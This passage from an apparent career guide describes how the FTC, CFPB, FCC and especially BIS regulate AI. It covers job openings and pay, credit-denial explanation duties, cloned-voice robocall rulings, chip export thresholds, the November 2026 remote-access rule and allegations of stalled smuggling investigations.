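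Lawyers have more openings. The FTC's *General Attorney (Trade Regulation)* (2026) vacancy, posted in August, offered $102,415 to $197,200 for work from the first decision to investigate through trial or settlement. The lowest grade required one year of legal experience and the highest required five. New hires were to focus on practices affecting children and families, including investigations of medical treatment for gender dysphoria in minors. The job title didn't mention this focus, so reading the whole notice helps applicants find out what the leadership wants them to work on.

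The FTC's *Attorney Advisor Job in Washington, DC* (2026), posted in January, advertised three positions for lawyers in the Office of Policy Planning, paying $121,785 to $158,322. Applicants needed two years of experience, and those hired might face a two-year trial period. Their duties included drafting rules and running Section 6(b) studies, which involve researching an industry, negotiating what companies hand over and writing a report based on that material.

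The September 2025 study of companion chatbots is an example of such work, though the Bureau of Consumer Protection leads it. The FTC voted 3–0 to send orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The orders covered safety testing and how the companies make money from users' engagement, approve characters, enforce age limits and use what people tell the chatbots. The FTC does not appear to have published any findings yet. That isn't unusual, since its study of social media and video streaming companies ran from December 2020 to September 2024, and by then some of the products had changed considerably.

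Hiring at the FTC depends on a budget that has been shrinking. Chair Ferguson told Congress in 2025 that the agency had cut nearly 100 people, leaving 1,221, according to MLex's *US FTC chair says staff will be at lowest level*. Congress then funded 1,100 full-time positions for fiscal 2026, according to Epstein Becker Green's *FTC Submits Budget Request for FY 2027*. The FTC has requested 1,183 for 2027. But Ferguson told MLex (2026) that the extra money was for expensive lawsuits and for antitrust economists, lawyers and paralegals, so AI consumer protection may get little of it.

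### Credit denials and the CFPB

The CFPB enforces one of the clearest duties on companies that use AI to make decisions. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and its implementing regulation, a lender that refuses an application must tell the applicant within 30 days and either give the specific main reasons or explain how to get them. "You did not reach our minimum score" is not specific enough. In 2022 the CFPB said that lenders could not use the complexity of their algorithm as an excuse for failing to explain a refusal. In 2023 it added that they could not tick the nearest reason on a standard form if the real reason was something else, such as the applicant's shopping habits.

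With a traditional points-based score, finding the reasons for a denial is mostly arithmetic. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just qualified, then report the factors with the biggest shortfalls. Machine-learning models are harder to explain because the effect of one factor often depends on the others. Income might matter a great deal for someone with high debts but hardly at all for someone with none. Two reasonable methods of measuring how much each factor contributed can therefore rank the reasons differently.

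Technologists can test a lender's explanation for denying credit by changing the stated factor and running the model again. If the lender cites an applicant's debts but the decision stays the same no matter how much the debts are lowered, the explanation is suspect.

The CFPB also has examiners, who inspect large banks and some other lenders without first suspecting a violation. In January 2025 it reported that examiners had found credit card lenders using models with more than 1,000 input variables, and had told some of them to improve how they checked the reasons they gave for denying credit. This is closer to routine inspection of AI systems than anything the FTC can do under Section 5.

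The duty remains intact, but the CFPB has been weakened. In February 2025 its acting director, Russell Vought, ordered staff to stop most work. The Verge reported that the new leadership also dismissed technologists. In April the leadership tried to lay off about 1,500 of the bureau's roughly 1,700 employees, but a judge blocked the layoffs. In July, Congress cut the maximum the bureau can draw from the Federal Reserve by almost half. The administration then argued that the Federal Reserve had no earnings from which to fund the bureau. A judge rejected that argument in December, and Vought requested $145 million the following month.

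The bureau's AI policy has moved in the same direction. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, and in November it proposed to remove disparate-impact claims from its credit discrimination rule. Lenders must still give reasons, because the statute requires it. Applicants can sue to enforce that duty, and the FTC can enforce it against lenders that aren't banks. Someone who wants to work on algorithmic lending would do better for now at the FTC, a banking regulator or a state attorney general's office, and could reconsider the CFPB if its leadership changes.

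### Cloned voices, state AI laws and the FCC

The FCC's main AI ruling, issued unanimously in February 2024, holds that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. That 1991 law bars most calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" without the recipient's consent, so a caller who uses a cloned voice needs the same consent as one who plays a recording.

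The ruling came weeks after a robocall imitated President Biden's voice and urged New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary. Investigators trace such a call back from one phone company to the next, and engineers check how each company verified the caller's number. The FCC later fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million, and the phone company Lingo Telecom agreed to pay $1 million. Both penalties concerned false or badly verified caller ID, so the FCC could have pursued them without a ruling on AI.

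The FCC's ruling makes it easier for people to sue over cloned voices, but the Supreme Court weakened it in June 2025 by holding that trial courts don't have to follow the agency's reading of the 1991 law. The reading will probably survive anyway, since a synthetic voice is artificial in any ordinary sense of the word.

The legal basis for the FCC's role in the dispute over state AI laws is much weaker. In his December 2025 executive order, Trump told the FCC chair to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The FCC was to start within 90 days of the Commerce Department identifying the state laws it considered too burdensome.

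Lawyers working on that proceeding have to find a statute that covers AI models. The FCC regulates communications by wire and radio, and a model isn't a phone call or a broadcast just because people reach it over the internet. In a 2019 case about internet providers, an appeals court held that the FCC can't override the states where it has no power to regulate. After *Loper Bright*, the agency also can't count on courts to defer to its reading of the law, so staff could spend years writing and defending a disclosure standard that then fails in court.

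The FCC employs lawyers, engineers and economists, but it expects its staff to shrink from 1,404 full-time equivalents in fiscal 2026 to 1,294 in 2027 through retirements and other departures, according to TV Technology's *FCC Plans Spending, Regulatory Fee Revenue Reductions in FY 2027*. It may still replace some specialists who leave, and an engineer who understands telephone networks has a better chance of being hired than someone whose only expertise is AI.

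## Export controls at the Bureau of Industry and Security, and the staff who run them

BIS can stop a sale in advance, while the FTC, CFPB and FCC mostly act after a company has broken the law. The goods BIS controls include the chips companies need to build AI.

### Why chips give BIS influence over AI

Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks or months, and serving it to millions of users also takes many chips. Very few companies can make these chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading ones, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. US rules also cover chips made abroad with American technology, so a chip can need a US licence even if it never enters the United States. BIS therefore has a say in which foreign companies can train and run the largest models, and where.

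The bureau's control over chip exports is far from complete. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on China, found procurement documents showing that the Chinese military kept buying Nvidia chips while using more of Huawei's. FDD concludes that China still lacks good alternatives, which suggests the controls matter, but the purchases show that chips still get through. According to *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026), Nvidia has argued that selling weaker chips to China keeps the country dependent on the United States and stops it from developing its own. President Trump partly accepted this and agreed to allow sales of the H200, an older but still powerful chip, in exchange for a 25 per cent tariff.

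### How a chip becomes controlled

BIS's main statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It gave existing export rules a firmer legal basis and told BIS to control "emerging and foundational" technologies that are essential to national security. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), a review by Congress's audit office, describes how BIS looks for these technologies. The bureau works with the departments of Defense, Energy and State, consults committees of technical experts, asks for public comment and tries to get allies to adopt the same controls.

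The Commerce Control List gives each controlled item a code and a technical description. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign companies that pose a security risk and restricts what anyone may sell them.

BIS moved faster on AI chips, controlling their export in October 2022 through an interim final rule. It could do this because Congress exempted most export control work from the general law on agency rulemaking. The exemption also covers that law's provisions on court review, so *Loper Bright* threatens BIS's rules much less than the FTC's. A company that dislikes a chip rule usually has to lobby against it rather than sue. But new leaders can also undo a rule quickly.

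Engineers help decide which chips a rule covers. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip usually runs about twice as fast on numbers half as long, so multiplying by bit length makes speeds at different lengths comparable. Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, which is above the main threshold of 4,800.

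The 2022 rule's second test limited it to chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia then made the A800 for China, a version of its A100 chip with the same computing power but a data-transfer speed of 400 gigabytes a second. A year after the rule, BIS dropped the data-transfer test and added one based on performance relative to the chip's area. If someone had foreseen the workaround and persuaded the bureau to write a rule that prevented it, China would have had one less year to buy these chips legally.

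### One application, from filing to inspection

Suppose an American supplier wants to ship 2,000 H100s to a Malaysian-owned data centre. Such shipments have required a licence since November 2026. The supplier applies online and describes the chips, the buyer and the intended use. A BIS licensing officer, often an engineer, checks that the supplier has classified the chips correctly and that the order makes sense. For example, a new company with no obvious customers has little reason to want 2,000 H100s. BIS also screens the buyer against its watch lists and may write a report on the risk the buyer poses.

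Defense, Energy and State can review any application, and each recommends approving it, denying it or returning it without a decision. If they disagree, the application goes to the interagency Operating Committee. A department that loses there can appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, then to a cabinet-level board and finally to the president. The regulations allow 90 days to decide the application or refer it to the president, though the count can pause while BIS waits for information from the applicant.

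GAO found that reviewers didn't have ready access to all the evidence. BIS processed applications in its own unclassified system and sent them to the other departments through a classified one. It kept its reports on buyers on a separate classified site that few people outside BIS could open, and Energy officials sometimes didn't know that a report existed. Reviewers told GAO that they had sometimes recommended denial just to start a dispute and get the missing information. That slows the process and makes the departments appear to disagree more than they do.

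Reviewers can also ask for conditions on a licence, such as a limit on who may use the chips. Defense officials said BIS had removed conditions from seven licences after the Operating Committee agreed to them. BIS acknowledged doing this for five, and said the conditions either repeated promises the exporter had already made or didn't apply to the deal. Defense learned of the changes only when its staff looked up the old licences as precedents for new ones. GAO recommended that BIS consult the other departments before changing their conditions, and Commerce agreed.

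After the chips arrive, BIS can send someone to check on them, sometimes an export control officer based at a US embassy or consulate. An officer can compare serial numbers with the shipping records, but that shows only where the chips were that day. Finding out who rents them over the internet requires customer and usage records and someone who can interpret them. BIS made 1,509 checks before or after shipment in 2023, about one for every 25 licence applications it processed.

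BIS special agents can open a criminal investigation when chips go missing. The 2018 act lets them search shipments at the border and work undercover. Justice Department prosecutors bring the criminal cases, which carry up to 20 years in prison. Commerce lawyers handle civil penalties, which can reach twice the value of the deal. The FTC has no comparable penalties for a first violation of Section 5.

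### BIS jobs and pay

The grade 13 engineer post that BIS advertised in February 2026 paid up to $197,200. Federal engineering jobs generally require an engineering degree or equivalent training, so a machine-learning researcher's computer science degree may not qualify. The best preparation is experience with chips, servers or data-centre networks, because the work involves judging what hardware can do and whether a buyer's story is plausible.

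Export policy analysts draft rules, prepare cases for the interagency committees and study how companies get around controls. They usually don't need a particular degree. An ordinary grade 13 salary in Washington is $121,785 to $158,322 in 2026. Lawyers advise on what the statute allows and argue penalty cases, and they need a law degree and a licence to practise. Much of the evidence is classified, so many of these jobs require a security clearance.

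Special agents are criminal investigators who carry firearms and normally have to join before they turn 37. Federal investigators usually get 25 per cent extra pay for working irregular hours, which would bring a grade 13 agent in Washington to at least $152,000. Export control officers are usually experienced agents, so a post abroad is not a realistic first job.

A post on LessWrong, an online forum where many people discuss AI risk, recommended BIS's engineer and analyst jobs but estimated that their impact would be modest. That seems right for licensing. In 2023 BIS processed about 174 applications for every position in Export Administration, the arm that issues licences and writes rules. Many applications concerned goods such as firearms, and one officer's opinion rarely settles an important case. The stronger argument for these jobs is that few people in a small bureau understand AI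 hardware well enough to notice when a draft rule would allow another chip like Nvidia's A800.

### How BIS made and reversed its AI rules

The Biden administration issued its AI Diffusion framework in January 2025, a week before leaving office. It exempted 18 close allies from most limits, kept the tightest restrictions on countries under US arms embargoes, and capped chip sales to almost everyone else, by default at roughly 50,000 H100s per country through 2027. The framework also controlled the export of some model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model, so BIS would have regulated the most capable closed models directly.

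In May 2025, two days before most of the framework's requirements took effect, the Trump administration announced that BIS would not enforce them and promised a replacement. BIS did not formally rescind most of the framework until November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In the 18 months between, companies had to guess which parts still applied, particularly where the framework had repeated older guidance.

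FDD thinks the guidance that BIS issued in the meantime worked less well because it wasn't binding. Nazak Nikakhtar, who led BIS for part of Trump's first term, preferred the new approach. In a Bloomberg investigation that TTNews reprinted as *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, she called the case-by-case conditions for countries such as Saudi Arabia more stringent than countrywide caps. The conditions are confidential, so outsiders can't easily check whether she is right.

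On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance confirming that exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the company itself is located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) says that Chinese firms may have been able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences for 18 months, though administration officials disputed that a gap had ever existed. The dispute matters to investigators because some earlier sales may have been illegal if the requirement had applied all along, but a company could cite the confusion in its defence.

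#### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Chinese companies could still rent chips they weren't allowed to buy. As the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export. A Chinese developer could therefore legally train a model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia.

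The interim final rule that BIS released on 16 November 2026 mostly leaves that interpretation alone and controls the chips themselves. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if the customer's ultimate parent is based there. That is about 760 H100s, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. Leading developers train on tens of thousands of chips, so any serious attempt to train a frontier model would exceed the limit.

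The rule also covers some workarounds. A company can't avoid it by splitting a large job among data centres that operate as one, because BIS adds their computing power together. The owner of chips already abroad may need a licence if it starts renting them to Chinese customers. Data centres that were already providing this much computing power have 90 days from 19 November, when the rule took effect, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

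The rule adds licence requirements for selling the chips themselves to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It exempts sales to US-headquartered companies there if the seller reports them. It also makes it harder for chip factories to show that an unapproved designer's chip falls outside the tightest controls.

BIS relied on the 2018 act to issue the rule without prior public comment, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The law firm Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the rule's threshold and its method of adding up linked data centres. The firm also calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable".

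It isn't clear how much BIS's own staff shaped the rule. The bureau's press release, BIS (2026), says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Someone who knew the export regulations well must have worked on its 132 pages, but an analyst who wants to draft chip policy can't assume the drafting will happen at BIS.

### What limits the staff

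BIS was stretched before the current administration took office. It processed 53 per cent more licence applications in 2023 than in 2013, according to GAO, while the number of posts in Export Administration rose from 217 to 218. The bureau had not made a long-term staffing plan since 2016.

BIS has since lost many of its experienced people. TTNews reported in April 2026 that the bureau's headcount had fallen by 101, or 19 per cent, since 2024. Those who left included at least 15 licensing officers and the director responsible for semiconductor licences. An office that worked with allies on export controls was empty. A person familiar with the bureau said many of those who left were disgruntled and didn't want to change how they worked.

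The bureau's budget rose by 23 per cent for fiscal 2026, so money is not the main problem. Most of the increase was for hundreds of new enforcement jobs, so investigators have better prospects than people seeking new licensing posts. BIS aimed to have 100 more people in place by July.

Licensing has also slowed. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote in a July letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) that applications took 62 days on average in 2025, up from 38 in 2023. BIS processed 30,500 applications in 2025, a fifth below the average for 2019 to 2023. Warren opposes the administration, but her figures come largely from BIS's annual reports and press coverage. A person familiar with the bureau blamed the drop in the number processed partly on a 43-day government shutdown and a 15 per cent fall in applications submitted. Neither would explain why each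 application took longer unless staff numbers had fallen even faster or reviews had become more demanding.

There is some evidence that reviews have become more demanding. Several people told Bloomberg that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence and had a computer system for doing so. Earlier under secretaries rarely stepped into individual cases. House Oversight Democrats say career staff normally make the final decisions on individual licences. The White House defends closer control, saying the government used to rubber-stamp decisions with serious consequences for security. That is a fair reason for senior officials to review a large sale of AI chips, but a much weaker one for reviewing routine exports to allies.

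Leaders can also ignore good advice. In autumn 2025 Kessler pushed for a rule extending Entity List restrictions to subsidiaries of listed companies. Career staff warned it would be hard to implement, according to people familiar with the matter. China cited the rule when it restricted exports of rare earths, and the administration suspended it for a year as part of a trade truce. The person familiar with the bureau disputed this account, including the warning.

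#### The chip-smuggling allegations

The most serious complaints concern enforcement. Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company they suspected of smuggling Nvidia chips into China. Nvidia's general counsel then emailed them to ask about the case, writing that Kessler had given permission, according to a New York Times story quoted in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026). Officials feared that the contact had tainted the investigation and quickly moved it to the Justice Department, which is conducting a criminal inquiry.

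Later in November, CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* reported that former Commerce officials alleged the department under Secretary Howard Lutnick had failed to act on evidence of smuggling. They also described "chaos" and "micromanaging". Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026) describes a follow-up on 3 December, which reported that dozens of investigations had almost stopped in 2025 and that frustrated agents had begun taking cases to the FBI. One former official said, "Cases died inside Commerce." Raw Story's *Lutnick in hot water as new details emerge* (2026) reports that Lutnick's spokesperson called the allegations "completely false".

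Most of these accusers are anonymous, and some may resent how they left. The evidence that Commerce delayed restrictions on Megaspeed is better. Caputo and Curi, who interviewed six senior sources, report that Trump approved action against suspected smuggling in May, August and November 2026 and that Lutnick stalled each time. A Commerce spokesperson denied their account of a confrontation between Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and didn't immediately comment on the rest of the story. Two days later Bessent said on television that Treasury, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had wanted for months to list Megaspeed but that Commerce was in charge, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Lutnick is due to testify about Nvidia on 17 December.

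If these accounts are right, an agent at BIS can build a strong case and still see it stall. But other agencies may be able to use the evidence. The Megaspeed case continued at the Justice Department, and the FBI could take up others. A licensing officer or policy analyst has fewer alternatives, because no other agency can issue a BIS licence or publish an addition to the Entity List.

#### More enforcement, less contact with industry

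*Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026), an analysis for the think tank CSIS, describes BIS as emphasising enforcement and talking less to companies, and proposes four steps to keep compliance manageable. Talking less to companies has drawbacks even for people who want strict controls. The November rule relies on exporters, chip factories and data centres to find out who ultimately owns their customers. A company that can't get an answer from BIS may turn away lawful business or guess wrong and ship to a front company. BIS's engineers also lose a way to learn about new chips before they reach the market.

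Chip companies complained to Bloomberg that when they raised delays with Kessler, he told them to call him to get a licence approved. Calling him may work for a large company with lobbyists, but it bypasses the licensing staff. Companies of any size can comment on the November rule until 19 January 2027.
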